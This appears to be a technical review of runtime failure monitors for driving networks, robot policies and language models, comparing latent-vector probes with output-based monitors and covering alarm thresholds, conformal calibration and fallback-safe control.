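The first four kinds of failure might favour the outputs unfairly, because their definitions include the planned path, so a monitor that has the path already has half of the comparison that determines the label. The last two kinds provide a stricter test. Whether a path passes within a metre of a pedestrian depends on where the pedestrian will be, and whether it touches the road boundary depends on where the boundary is. The planner's latent vectors could contain this information, which the monitor without them did not have.

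Even so, the latent probe was no better at predicting close passes and was worse at predicting boundary contact. Adding latent vectors did not measurably improve predictions of boundary contact. For close passes, Advani and colleagues compared separate monitors but did not report a result for the combination. Two monitors with equal AUROCs can still catch different failures, so latent vectors could most plausibly help with predicting close passes. But neither monitor predicted them well. A second latent probe, which used the vectors for the 32 most confidently detected road users, did no better, with an AUROC of 0.697.

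### Detecting turns instead of errors

The AUROCs above 0.9 for heading errors are misleading. Heading errors are rare when the car drives straight and common when it turns, so a monitor can score well just by detecting turns. The driving command alone predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.795.

For example, suppose 30 of 100 turning frames and 18 of 900 straight frames are failures. A monitor that scores every turning frame 1 and every straight frame 0 has an AUROC of 0.78, although it doesn't distinguish failures from successes among the turning frames. When Advani and colleagues looked only at strongly curved paths, where most heading errors occur, every monitor performed close to chance.

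Sideways errors have the same problem to a lesser extent. They occur in 24.7% of frames on nearly straight paths and 52.5% on strongly curved ones, where the best AUROC falls to about 0.70. Similarly, in language models, a score can reflect the topic of an answer more than its correctness. A monitor that slows the car at every bend may still be useful, but it doesn't require access to latent vectors.

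### How can outputs beat the latent vectors behind them?

If a network computes its output from a latent vector alone, that vector contains all the information in the output. With unlimited data and a flexible enough probe, a latent monitor would therefore do at least as well as an output monitor. Advani and colleagues' result is consistent with this because their experiments differ from this ideal case in three ways.

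The first difference is how much each monitor has to learn from a limited number of labelled failures. VAD's final layers have already learned to turn latent vectors into a path, and the output monitor starts with that finished path. A probe on the latent vector has to learn any useful part of that conversion for itself, while also ignoring many irrelevant directions among its 512 inputs. Extra inputs can also make a monitor worse by giving it more chance patterns to learn, which may explain the slightly lower AUROCs in the "Both" column.

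The probes were also small, with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units for VAD. A larger probe might extract more information from the same vectors, but it would need more training data. Advani and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tried every kind of monitor.

Finally, the tested latent vectors may lack information that the other monitor had. The planner's vector may not retain the car's speed, which matters a great deal for these failures. A 10% error in speed puts the planned path off by 6 m after three seconds at 20 m per second, but by only 0.9 m at 3 m per second. After three seconds, 79.2% of paths were more than a metre too far ahead or behind, while 31.5% were more than a metre off to the side. For LaneSegNet, the researchers averaged the bird's-eye-view grid into four blocks and then reduced it to 128 numbers. This probably removed much of the detail about lane shape that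 the network itself could still use.

In this experiment, these latent vectors did not measurably improve the probes' predictions, but the networks' internal computations may still contain further information about failure.

### Monitoring a robot through its actions alone

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from robot arms. At each step, its monitor measures how much the new plan differs from the last one where they overlap, and how large the planned movements are. It also receives the elapsed time and a task description. Like SAFE, it learns from both successful and failed attempts, so both sides of the comparison use failure labels.

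Huang and colleagues scored only the first quarter of each attempt, which largely keeps a monitor from succeeding just by detecting that an attempt has run too long. ActProbe's AUROC averaged 0.773 on familiar tasks and 0.738 on new ones, while SAFE-MLP's fell from 0.762 to 0.648. SAFE-MLP's larger drop fits the limited-data explanation, since a latent vector also encodes the objects and the scene, and a probe can learn details that don't carry over to another task. SAFE-MLP had its clearest win on familiar tasks with OpenVLA, which outputs one movement at a time and so has no overlapping plans to compare.

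The task description accounts for much of ActProbe's advantage. In a test on five categories of task, ActProbe averaged 0.768 with the description and 0.673 without it, while SAFE-MLP averaged 0.657. Huang and colleagues compared the two monitors but didn't test whether adding latent vectors to ActProbe would improve it.

Their test on a real robot was too small and difficult to settle much. They trained the monitors in simulation with one type of robot and used them on another, a humanoid picking up a pear or a milk carton. ActProbe was right in 11 of 24 attempts and SAFE-MLP in 5. At least one of two simple strategies, always raising an alarm or never raising one, would have been right 12 or more times.

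### Where internal signals win

The clearest evidence for latent vectors comes from supervised probes. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that most steps in a failed attempt are normal, so labelling every step as a failure trains the probe on mostly wrong labels. They instead trained their probe to score the most suspicious step of a failed attempt higher than the most suspicious step of a successful one, and encouraged it to keep scores high after their sharpest rise within a failed attempt.

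On new tasks with OpenVLA, this probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failed and successful attempts) was 83.4%. Two scores based on disagreement between actions reached 62.4% and 60.4%. Balanced accuracy for the Mahalanobis distance fell from 67.0% on familiar tasks to 51.3% on new ones, even though Park and colleagues had extended the method to use failed attempts as well. When they trained a similar probe with the same label at every step, its accuracy dropped by 19.4 percentage points. How a probe learns from failures can therefore matter about as much as whether the monitor uses latent vectors or actions.

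Mahato and Ren's OpenVLA probe outperformed action disagreement by an even larger margin. But the steps shortly before a failure come later in the attempt than the steps they were compared with. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that the probe may partly detect progress through the task, which a clock could also measure.

Results from other networks leave the same question open. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained a world model to predict what a two-armed robot's cameras and sensors would record next as it handled cables in a data centre. The model's uncertainty distinguished successful from failed attempts with 92.0% accuracy, compared with 42.6% for a score based on the smoothness of the robot's motion. There were 16 test attempts, and a human operator controlled the robot remotely. The result shows that latent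 vectors from a separate model can be useful when no neural network controls the robot, but smoothness is a weak baseline.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) splits a VLA's latent vectors into named features, such as "gripper near the bowl". In simulation with π0.5, a monitor using these features had an AUROC of 0.991 and half as many false alarms as one using the full latent vectors, which had an AUROC of 0.988. On a real robot, both kinds of monitor reached only 0.60 to 0.74, with confidence intervals that included 0.5. The main results don't include a monitor based on outputs alone. The named features can help explain an alarm. If the feature for closing the gripper is active but the one for being near the bowl isn't, the robot is probably closing its gripper too early.

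The table groups the direct comparisons by whether each monitor learned from examples of failure.

| Comparison | Latent monitor learned from failures | Output monitor learned from failures | Better monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Yes | No | Latent, on average |
| Park and colleagues | Yes | No | Latent |
| Mahato and Ren | Yes | No | Latent |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | No | No | Latent, with a built-in clock |
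| Seligmann and colleagues | No | No | Output, usually |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Output on new tasks, similar on familiar ones |
| Advani and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Output, usually |

When both monitors learned from failures, latent vectors had no overall advantage. An engineer with labelled failures should therefore first train a monitor on the outputs, the system's state and the elapsed time, then check whether latent vectors improve it. Without labels, the choice is less clear, because the two comparisons in which neither monitor used them gave opposite results.

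### How far the driving result extends

Advani and colleagues studied only two driving networks, and the nuScenes dataset may be unusually favourable to their second monitor. They note that earlier researchers built a competitive planner for this dataset using only the car's own motion. In a dataset with more varied traffic, the car's state might be less informative about the planner's errors, and the latent vectors might add more. They also didn't test fog, new cities or damaged cameras. Under such changes, novelty scores could become more useful, while a monitor trained on ordinary outputs might fail along with the planner.

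Their definition of failure for LaneSegNet also leaves out some serious errors. It measures only the position of lanes the network found, and excludes frames in which no predicted lane matched a real one. A monitor that uses only the predicted lanes might have more trouble detecting a missing lane, and the camera's latent vectors could help in that case.

The planning data are open-loop, meaning that VAD's plans never moved the car. If VAD planned a path that drifted a metre to the left, the next recorded image still came from where the human had driven. In a real decision loop, the car would follow VAD's planned path, and a small error could lead to a view absent from its training data. The recordings contain no situations caused this way, so we can't tell from the results whether latent vectors would give an earlier warning in them than the outputs would.

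## How does a score become a decision?

A monitor compares each new score with a threshold and raises an alarm if the score is higher. Because it does this repeatedly, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. If a monitor checks ten frames a second and falsely flags 5% of normal frames, it flags about 1,800 of the 36,000 frames in an hour, or one every two seconds. To average one false alarm an hour, it could flag only 0.003% of normal frames. A threshold that strict may miss most failures, even if the score has a high AUROC.

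A high AUROC doesn't ensure early alarms either. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on simulated agents that encounter a fault partway through a run. The detector with the highest AUROC took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest score from normal validation runs. When the fault was a delay in the agent's observations, its AUROC was 0.697 and it took 323 steps to raise an alarm. The fastest detector took 73 steps, but its AUROC was 0.533, barely better than guessing.

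### Waiting for more evidence

A persistence rule raises an alarm only after several flagged frames in a row. If false flags were independent, three in a row would occur about four times an hour in the example. But consecutive frames look alike, so false flags tend to cluster. Suppose the monitor still flags 5% of normal frames, but each flagged frame has an 80% chance of being followed by another. There would then be about 360 runs of false flags an hour, about 230 of them at least three frames long.

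The rule also delays real alarms. If the score exceeds the threshold on 60% of frames during a failure, the monitor needs 1.7 frames on average to flag one, but 9.1 to flag three in a row. The extra 7.4 frames take about 0.7 seconds, in which a car at 20 m per second travels 15 m.

Smoothing averages recent scores, so one odd frame has less effect, but a real rise takes longer to show. Ward and colleagues, for example, smooth their robot's scores over 50 steps and give the latest ones the most weight.

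A cumulative sum can use evidence that is too weak to cross a threshold in any single frame. It adds up

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + e_t),

where e_t is positive for a suspicious input and negative for an ordinary one, and raises an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold h. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) uses this method to detect unknown ships from the nearest-neighbour distances of their radio signals. Each burst from an unknown ship adds 2.22 on average, so an alarm takes roughly h/2.22 bursts. With h = 11.4, the median delay was 5.8 bursts, but 13.8% of the 50-burst trials with known ships caused false alarms. With h = 87, only 1.0% did, but the monitor missed 37% of unknown ships, since 87/2.22 is already 39 of the 50 bursts.

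When both methods had a false-alarm rate of 5% per trial, the cumulative sum caught 85.3% of unknown ships, while a single-burst threshold caught 65.9%. But the cumulative sum had a longer delay, 17.4 bursts compared with 10.8.

Whether the delay is acceptable depends on how much time remains to act. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) compares several signals of failure in a VLA. Disagreement between the robot's plans under reworded instructions weakly predicted failure at the first step, with an AUROC of about 0.60. Two other signals reached 0.70 to 0.79, but only around step 12, when little of the attempt was left. The earlier signal may therefore prevent more failures, even though it predicts them less accurately.

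### Weighing a missed failure against a needless stop

The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the chance that the system fails if it carries on, M the cost of a missed failure, and S the cost of a needless stop. Carrying on has an expected cost of pM. If stopping always prevents the failure, and only a needless stop costs anything, stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)S. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

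p > S / (S + M).

If a missed failure does 99 times as much harm as a needless stop, the system should stop whenever the chance of failure exceeds 1%. If the alarm comes so late that stopping prevents only a tenth of failures, M/10 replaces M in the formula, and the threshold rises to about 9%. *Probabilistic Sensing, Deterministic Authority* (2026) traces the idea of using a threshold to reject inputs to C. K. Chow, an early researcher in pattern recognition.

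The formula requires a probability, but most novelty scores are distances. With enough labelled failures, an engineer can compare thresholds by their total cost without converting distances to probabilities. Suppose 100 of 10,000 attempts would fail. The last two columns give the cost in units of S.

| Threshold | Failures caught | Needless stops | Cost if M = 50S | Cost if M = 500S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
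| High | 50 | 99 | 2,599 | 25,099 |
| Medium | 80 | 495 | 1,495 | 10,495 |
| Low | 90 | 1,980 | 2,480 | 6,980 |

Lowering the threshold from medium to low catches ten more failures and adds 1,485 needless stops, or about 149 for each extra failure caught. This is worthwhile if one missed failure does more harm than 149 needless stops.

A milder response makes false alarms less disruptive. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a drone controller that makes several predictions of the next latent vector and slows the drone as they disagree more. As disagreement rises from a lower threshold to an upper one, the drone's speed decreases linearly from full speed to a set minimum. A filter passes on any rise in disagreement at once but lets it fall only gradually. If the disagreement goes 1, 5, 1, 1 and the filter gives each lower new value a weight of 0.2, the filtered values are 1, 5, 4.2 and 3.6. Unlike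 a persistence rule, this adds no delay, but a single false spike slows the drone for several steps.

### Calibrating without failures

Conformal calibration sets a threshold using only the scores of successful runs. Suppose nine successful runs score 1.2, 1.5, 1.9, 2.0, 2.3, 2.8, 3.1, 3.6 and 4.4, and we accept false alarms in 20% of successful runs. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. We set the threshold at 3.6 because the next score exceeds it only if it ranks in the top two, which has a probability of 2/10.

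In general, with n runs and a target rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Nine runs are just enough for a 10% target, which requires the ninth score, 4.4. A 5% target would require a tenth score, which nine runs don't provide. It needs at least 19 runs. Collecting enough runs can be a problem for robots, because each run takes time. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) used only five calibration runs on a real robot, too few for a 10% target, so its monitor was set to a 50% target, and the paper reports no false-alarm rate for that test.

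The "+ 1" matters in small samples. With ten runs and a 20% target, the formula selects the ninth score. Without the correction, it would select the eighth, and the false-alarm rate would be 3/11, or 27%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the correction and so describes its error level as approximate.

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. With nine runs and a 20% target, about 7% of calibration sets would produce a threshold with an actual false-alarm rate above 40%. More runs reduce this variation.

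The guarantee also covers only false alarms. If a score were pure noise, conformal calibration could still limit false alarms to 10%, but the monitor would catch only 10% of failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that the guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms on successful runs in unfamiliar conditions, so a robot that works well in a new kitchen might set off the alarm every time.

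### Why a thousand frames are not a thousand examples

The ranking argument requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Scores from frames in one trajectory are not exchangeable, because the frames share weather, route and objects, and each frame resembles the one before.

Suppose we calibrate on ten drives of 1,000 frames each. Scores stay below 3 on the nine dry drives and are spread evenly between 3 and 5 on the rainy one. To flag 5% of all frames, we would set the threshold at 4, and all 500 flagged frames would come from the rainy drive. The monitor would then raise no alarms on the next dry drive and flag half the frames on the next rainy one. The 10,000 frames include only one rainy drive, so they provide little evidence about how scores behave in rain.

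A common remedy is to calibrate on one number per trajectory, such as its highest score. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) takes another approach, using monitors that limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm during a run. Such a monitor typically starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it at each step by how many times more likely the new observation is under a faulty system than under a normal one. If the system is normal, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the run lasts. In each of 148 test cases without a real fault, the false-alarm rate over 300 runs stayed below the chosen limit. But this approach requires a probabilistic model of normal behaviour, which is hard to obtain for a latent vector with thousands of coordinates.

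Calibrated thresholds can also fail after conditions change. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, a monitor that kept learning from new attempts had false-alarm rates of 8.2% to 8.9% on simulated tasks, compared with 8.2% to 23.2% for SAFE with a fixed threshold. When several changes built up together, the learning monitor's rate rose to between 19% and 37%. *EgoOddball* (2026) tested a simple timer that stopped an attempt once it had lasted longer than 95% of the successful calibration attempts. On a sorting task, the timer stopped 16.1% of successful test attempts instead of the expected 5%.

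### Three checks and a fixed rule

The simplest explicit proposal for turning latent vectors into decisions is Representation-Level Control Surfaces (RLCS), which Arshad (2026), in *Representation-Level Control Surfaces for Reliability Sensing*, implements as a package called resLIK for the statistical language R. It combines three checks:

- Typicality is the average distance of the coordinates from their reference means, in standard deviations: D = (1/n) Σ |zᵢ − μᵢ| / σᵢ.
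- Drift is the size of the latest change relative to the previous vector, ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖ / ‖z_{t−1}‖. The package converts it to a consistency score, e^(−drift).
- Agreement is the cosine similarity between latent vectors from two sources, such as a camera and a laser scanner.

By default, the rule returns ABSTAIN if D exceeds 3. If it doesn't, the rule returns DEFER when consistency is below 0.2 or agreement is below 0.3, and PROCEED otherwise. The *resLIK* documentation recommends stopping and switching to a safety model after ABSTAIN, and pausing, inspecting, logging or retrying after DEFER. Pausing is easy for software that processes documents but not for a car on a motorway.

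*Introduction to RLCS* works through an example with z = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1), reference means of 0 and standard deviations of 1. D is (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1)/3 = 0.267. The previous vector was (0.5, −0.2, 0), which has length 0.539, and the change from it has length 0.1. The drift is therefore 0.1/0.539 = 0.186, and the consistency is 0.83. D and the consistency are both well within their limits and there is no second source to compare, so the decision is PROCEED.

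The default limits are less suitable for a real latent vector. Suppose it has 1,024 independent coordinates and ten of them are 30 standard deviations off. The others are off by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, as they would be for any familiar input, so D is only 1.08 and the rule returns PROCEED. But the D values of familiar inputs vary so little that 1.08 is about 15 standard deviations above their mean. The problem with drift is that it depends on where the origin lies. A jump from (−2, 0) to (2, 0) has a drift of 2 and leads to DEFER. If we add 100 to the first coordinate of every vector, the same jump has a drift of 0.04 and passes.

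Since any one check can stop the system, false alarms add up. If each of the three checks has a 5% false-alarm rate and they err independently, at least one gives a false alarm 14% of the time. FIPER, the monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), instead raises an alarm only when its scores for the robot's observations and actions both exceed their thresholds. Suppose two independent checks catch 80% and 70% of failures, and each has a 5% false-alarm rate. Requiring both to go off catches 56% of failures with a 0.25% false-alarm rate, while requiring only one catches 94% with a 9.75% false-alarm rate.

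The package's only extended demonstration uses synthetic data. *End-to-End RLCS Demonstration* generates a random walk of 50 steps in five dimensions, adds a jump at step 21 and noise at step 30, and uses a fixed random formula in place of a trained encoder. It prints ABSTAIN at all 49 steps tested, including the normal ones. This contradicts the stated rule, because at least three-quarters of the D values were below 1.81. The highest was 3.64, so the code may have compared the whole batch's maximum with the limit. In that case, a system that checks one vector at a time would avoid the problem. No test of RLCS on a trained network, robot or vehicle appears to have been published.

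### Choosing a language model's next step

In *Multi-Head Latent Control*, Ghasemabadi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model's latent vectors to decide what to do with a doubtful answer. They trained two small networks, called heads, on the vectors of the tokens the model generates, and left the model unchanged. The capability head reads the last layer and estimates, from 0 to 1, whether the model's answer is good enough. If the estimate is below 0.8, the system defers to a larger model. Otherwise, the resolution head reads a middle layer and scores three alternatives to answering: asking for more information, using a tool, or abstaining. The system takes the highest-scoring option if its score exceeds 0.5, and otherwise gives the answer.

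The capability head was trained on 120,000 examples, and another language model graded each answer against a reference. The table shows how well a small model with this head performed. AndroidWorld consists of tasks on a phone, ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can find the right place on a screen, and MMLU-Pro contains exam questions.

| Models | Test | Small alone | Large alone | Combined | Saving compared with large alone |
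|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 4B and 32B | AndroidWorld | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 91% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B and 27B | AndroidWorld | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 86% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B and 27B | ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 40% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B and 27B | MMLU-Pro | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 61% |

On ScreenSpot-Pro, the combined system scored 0.64 and spent 60% as much on the large model as a system that always used it. Sending a random 60% of the questions to the large model would have scored about 0.58, so the head clearly does better than chance. The savings are calculated as if the small model were free, because it runs locally.

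The comparisons with other signals are weaker. When Ghasemabadi and colleagues told the small model not to answer if unsure, it deferred on only 4 of 1,581 ScreenSpot-Pro questions, so its score hardly changed. They also show that the average probability of an answer's last 100 tokens separates right from wrong answers much less clearly than the head does. But neither alternative was trained on labelled errors. Without a comparison to a classifier trained on the model's text and probabilities, we can't tell how much the latent vectors add. The same is true of most of the robot experiments.

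The resolution head raised the accuracy of a two-billion-parameter model's choices from 52.7% to 65.1% on When2Call, which tests whether a model chooses correctly between answering, asking a question, using a tool and abstaining. Only the head had been trained on When2Call, so some of the gain may come from learning the test's format.

Another experiment used the capability head to decide when to search the web for answers to TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions. For the 9B model, the score rose from 0.624 to 0.858, and the number of searches rose from 39 to 357. These scores seem to measure the decision to search more than the final answers. For all five models without the head, the score equals the share of questions the model could answer unaided plus the share on which it made a needed search. If the score is calculated this way, always searching would give a perfect score. The head's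 training data also included TriviaQA questions.

The head's usefulness depends heavily on its training data. On ScreenSpot-Pro, its AUROC was 0.84 after training on the full mixture, which includes other screen tasks, but 0.62 after training only on visual mathematics. Even with the full mixture, its estimates differed from the actual success rates by 0.31 on average. A threshold of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean an 80% chance of success, and the cost formula can't use these estimates directly.

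The system can also decide before the answer is complete. For one model, a head that read only the first 200 tokens had an average AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.86 for the full answer. With only 50 tokens, the average AUROC dropped to 0.66.

### Acting only when similar cases went well

*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derives the threshold from a limit on wrong actions. Three language models debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system either acts on their joint answer or continues. If it hasn't acted after the last round, it defers to a person.

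To decide, the system describes the debate by two numbers: the average probability the models give their top answer, and its lead over the second. It then finds the k most similar calibration debates and calculates a cautious estimate of the chance that the answer is right:

L = q − b − √(ln(T·m/δ) / 2k).

Here q is the share of those k debates in which the answer was right, and b allows for those debates being similar but not identical to the new one. The last term allows for chance variation in a sample of k debates. In that term, T is the number of rounds, m is the number of values of k the method tries, and δ is the accepted chance that the estimate is too high.

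With T = 4, m = 3, δ = 0.03 and k = 512, the last term is 0.076. If the answer was right in 500 of the 512 debates and b is 0.03, then L is 0.977 − 0.03 − 0.076, or about 0.87. Suppose the user accepts wrong actions on up to 20% of questions. The method reserves 3 percentage points for δ and 2 for information lost by reducing the debate to two numbers. This leaves 15 points, so the system acts if L is at least 0.85, as it is here. With a limit of 15%, L would have to be at least 0.90, so the system would continue or defer.

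The method is very cautious. With a limit of 10%, L would have to reach 0.95, but even 512 right answers out of 512 raise it to at most 0.924, so the system can never act. With a limit of 15%, the system acted on 29.8% of MMLU-Pro questions and was right on 98.0% of those. Wrong actions made up 0.6% of all questions, far below the limit. The method also needs a lot of data, since cutting the calibration debates from 5,319 to 1,329 lowered the share of questions it acted on from 26.8% to 0.1%.

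In their main results, Wang and colleagues report that the method acted on 28% to 84% of questions in four of the six test sets, while using only 9% to 12% of the permitted wrong actions. But the limits were so loose that acting on every final answer would have stayed within them in all six sets. For MMLU-Pro, the limit was 38%, and the models' final answers were wrong 16% of the time. When they tuned an ordinary confidence threshold to act as often as their method on the same four sets, its accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of their method's. The advantage of their method is that the user can set the limit before deployment, if the method's assumptions hold.

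Describing the debate with four numbers instead of one made the system act less often. With a limit of 15%, the share of questions it acted on fell from 30.7% to 26.5% on MMLU-Pro and from 75.5% to 70.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to neighbours being farther apart in higher dimensions, which increases b and so lowers L. The extra numbers also added almost no information. The third number, the probability of the second answer, is the first minus the second.

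All these numbers come from output probabilities, so they are not evidence about latent vectors. The same formula could use distances between latent vectors, but those vectors have thousands of coordinates, so b could easily become too large for the system ever to act. An engineer would first have to find a few directions that predict errors, and would still need thousands of labelled outcomes to calibrate the bound.

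## What must a system have ready when the alarm sounds?

An alarm prevents harm only if the system has a safe action ready, and neither stopping nor moving out of the way is always safe. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked hard but hit her too. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the software's fallback after a collision was either to pull over or to stay where it was, depending on the type and severity of collision it perceived. The Hill's *GM recalls nearly 1,000 driverless cars after San Francisco collision* reports that the software misclassified this collision, so the car tried to pull over. It dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, according to NBC Bay Area. The fallback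 failed because it relied on the car's perception of the collision, which was already wrong.

Staying put would have been better here, but it can be dangerous elsewhere. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the middle of intersections, where other cars had to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025). A fallback therefore has to be safe to carry out from the vehicle's current position and work with whatever information remains after a failure.

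### Planning a way out at every step

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, build both requirements into the controller. They start from model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller uses a model of the system's motion to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again. Their main example is an aircraft taxiing down a runway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. Their method, Fallback-Safe MPC, requires an engineer to specify:

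- The tolerated perception error, which is the largest error in the network's estimates that the controller has to cope with. For the aircraft, it is 1.3 m in position and 7 degrees in heading. Any larger error counts as a perception fault.
- The fallback measurement, which is the information that stays accurate during a fault. For the aircraft, it is the speed, which comes from internal sensors.
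- The recovery set, which is a set of safe states where the system can remain using only the fallback measurement. A stopped aircraft on the runway is in this set, because it can keep its brakes on without knowing its position. Similarly, a drone that has landed in a field can avoid mid-air collisions without an obstacle detector.

At each step, the controller makes two plans. The normal plan carries out the task using the network's estimates. The fallback plan uses only the fallback measurement and must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps. It must also keep the system safe under every tolerated perception error and every disturbance, such as wind, within known limits. Both plans must begin with the same action.

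Suppose the aircraft must stay within 6 m of the centre line, and its fallback is to brake in a straight line, which takes 10 m at its usual speed. The network estimates that the aircraft is 3 m from the centre line and pointing straight down the runway. If both estimates are off by the largest tolerated error, the aircraft is 4.3 m away and pointing 7 degrees outwards, so it drifts another 1.2 m sideways while braking. It stops 5.5 m from the centre line, so the fallback is valid. From an estimated 4 m, it could end up 6.5 m away and off the runway, so the controller must not let it reach that position at its usual speed. At half the speed, the aircraft needs only 2.5 m to stop and drifts 0.3 m, so an estimated 4 m is acceptable. The controller may therefore slow down or steer back towards the centre before anything has gone wrong.

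When the monitor raises an alarm, the controller carries out the rest of the previous step's fallback plan. That plan relied on an estimate that was still good, whereas a new plan would rely on the latest estimate, which may be wrong. The controller can pick up the fallback partway through because it began with the same action as the main plan, so the aircraft has already completed its first step.

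If there is no alarm, the controller also needs a valid fallback for the next step. It can always follow the rest of the old fallback plan and then stay in the recovery set. Sinha and colleagues use this argument to prove that the system stays safe if it starts with a valid fallback and the alarm comes no later than the first perception fault. The proof also assumes a correct model of the system's motion and a fallback measurement that never fails. For nonlinear systems, they propose checking a random sample of disturbances and errors instead of all of them, which makes the guarantee approximate.

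Tolerating a larger error makes the controller more cautious in normal operation, but tolerating a smaller one triggers the fallback more often.

### Calibrating on the first fault

No novelty score is certain to produce an alarm in time, so Sinha and colleagues limit the chance that the monitor misses the first fault. They do this by conformal calibration on recorded faults, whereas the calibration in the previous section uses successful runs to limit false alarms.

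Frames from the same run aren't exchangeable, but this method needs only one frame per run, the one with the first fault. Once the monitor catches that fault, the fallback takes over, so later scores don't matter. An engineer records many runs in which the true position is known and notes the anomaly score at the first fault of each, leaving out runs without a fault. If the runs are independent and the next one comes from the same conditions, its first-fault score is equally likely to take any place when ranked with the recorded scores.

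Suppose the engineer has recorded 20 faults, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds the lowest of the 20 scores. The monitor misses the next run's first fault only if that fault has the lowest score of all 21, which has a probability of 1/21, or 4.8%. With 99 recorded faults, the engineer could raise the threshold to the fourth-lowest score. The monitor would then miss 4% of first faults and raise fewer false alarms.

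In general, if a run contains a fault, the chance that the monitor misses it is at most

δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV,

where δ is the tolerance set in the alarm rule, n is the number of recorded faults, and TV measures any change between calibration and deployment. If nothing has changed and the total must be at most 5%, then 1/(n + 1) has to be less than 0.05 to leave room for a positive δ. This requires at least 20 recorded faults. With 19, δ would be zero and the monitor would raise an alarm at every step. A limit of 1% requires at least 100 faults.

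The same bound applies to the whole system, because the controller keeps it safe whenever the monitor doesn't miss a fault. The actual risk is often lower. If only a third of runs contain a fault, a 5% miss rate leaves at most 1.7% of runs unprotected, and some of those will end safely anyway.

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here it compares first faults during calibration with first faults during deployment. If fog causes 10% of the faults in deployment but there was no fog during calibration, TV could be 0.1, which would raise a 5% bound to 15%. The term is zero if the engineer collects the calibration data with the same controller and the same mix of conditions as in deployment. The engineer can do this safely by triggering the fallback as soon as the known true position reveals a fault.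 The term cannot be calculated for conditions that nobody anticipated. The guarantee therefore covers conditions that are new to the perception network, as long as calibration included them.

### What a poor score costs

The guarantee holds however poor the anomaly score is. If the score were pure noise, a threshold that caught 95% of faults would also flag about 95% of normal frames. The aircraft would brake almost as soon as it set off, which is safe but useless. A better score lets the monitor catch the same share of faults with fewer needless stops.

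The bound would therefore be the same whether an engineer used the Mahalanobis distance of a latent vector, a supervised probe or a monitor based on outputs. Latent vectors add value here if they reduce needless fallbacks at a given miss rate.

But "safe" means only that the system obeys the constraints written into the controller. The aircraft's constraint is to stay on the runway, and a needless stop satisfies it even if another plane is about to land. A car that stops in the middle of an intersection satisfies a rule that it stay on the road. If the constraints and the recovery set leave out such dangers, a poor score can still cause harm.

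### Tests on a simulated drone and aircraft

Sinha and colleagues first tested the controller on a simulated four-rotor drone, simplified to move only in a vertical plane. Its vision system normally located it to within 5 cm in each direction, but during a fault it reported random positions up to 10 m from the origin. The monitor was perfect and detected every fault immediately, so these tests evaluate planning, not anomaly scores.

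In one test, a drone's vision system failed 1.5 seconds into a landing. Fallback-Safe MPC aborted the landing and flew up into open space, while a controller that always trusted the vision system crashed. In another test, the drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. Fallback-Safe MPC kept a landing site on the near side within reach, slowed down, and switched to one on the far side once it had found a safe path there. A controller that looked for a fallback only after the fault crash-landed on the road.

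They tested the complete method in the flight simulator X-Plane 11, with a perception network they had trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings. In 20 runs without a fallback, heavy rain began partway through, and the aircraft left the runway every time. In the main test, on average a third of the runs had one of seven problems, including darkness, snow and motion blur. The problem began after 13 to 19 seconds and got worse over the next five.

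The anomaly score was the reconstruction error of a separate autoencoder, also trained on clear mornings, which compressed each image to 64 numbers. Pomerleau's early work used a similar score. The score doesn't measure where the latent vector lies, so the experiment is not evidence that latent distances signal reliability.

Sinha and colleagues calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on another 900. The miss rate stayed within the bound at every tolerance. With the bound set as low as 5%, the monitor almost never triggered the fallback in runs without a fault. With the bound at 10%, they observed no aircraft leaving the runway. In over 80% of the runs where the fallback triggered, the aircraft would otherwise have failed. In the rest, the stop wasn't needed, because a perception fault doesn't always lead to an accident.

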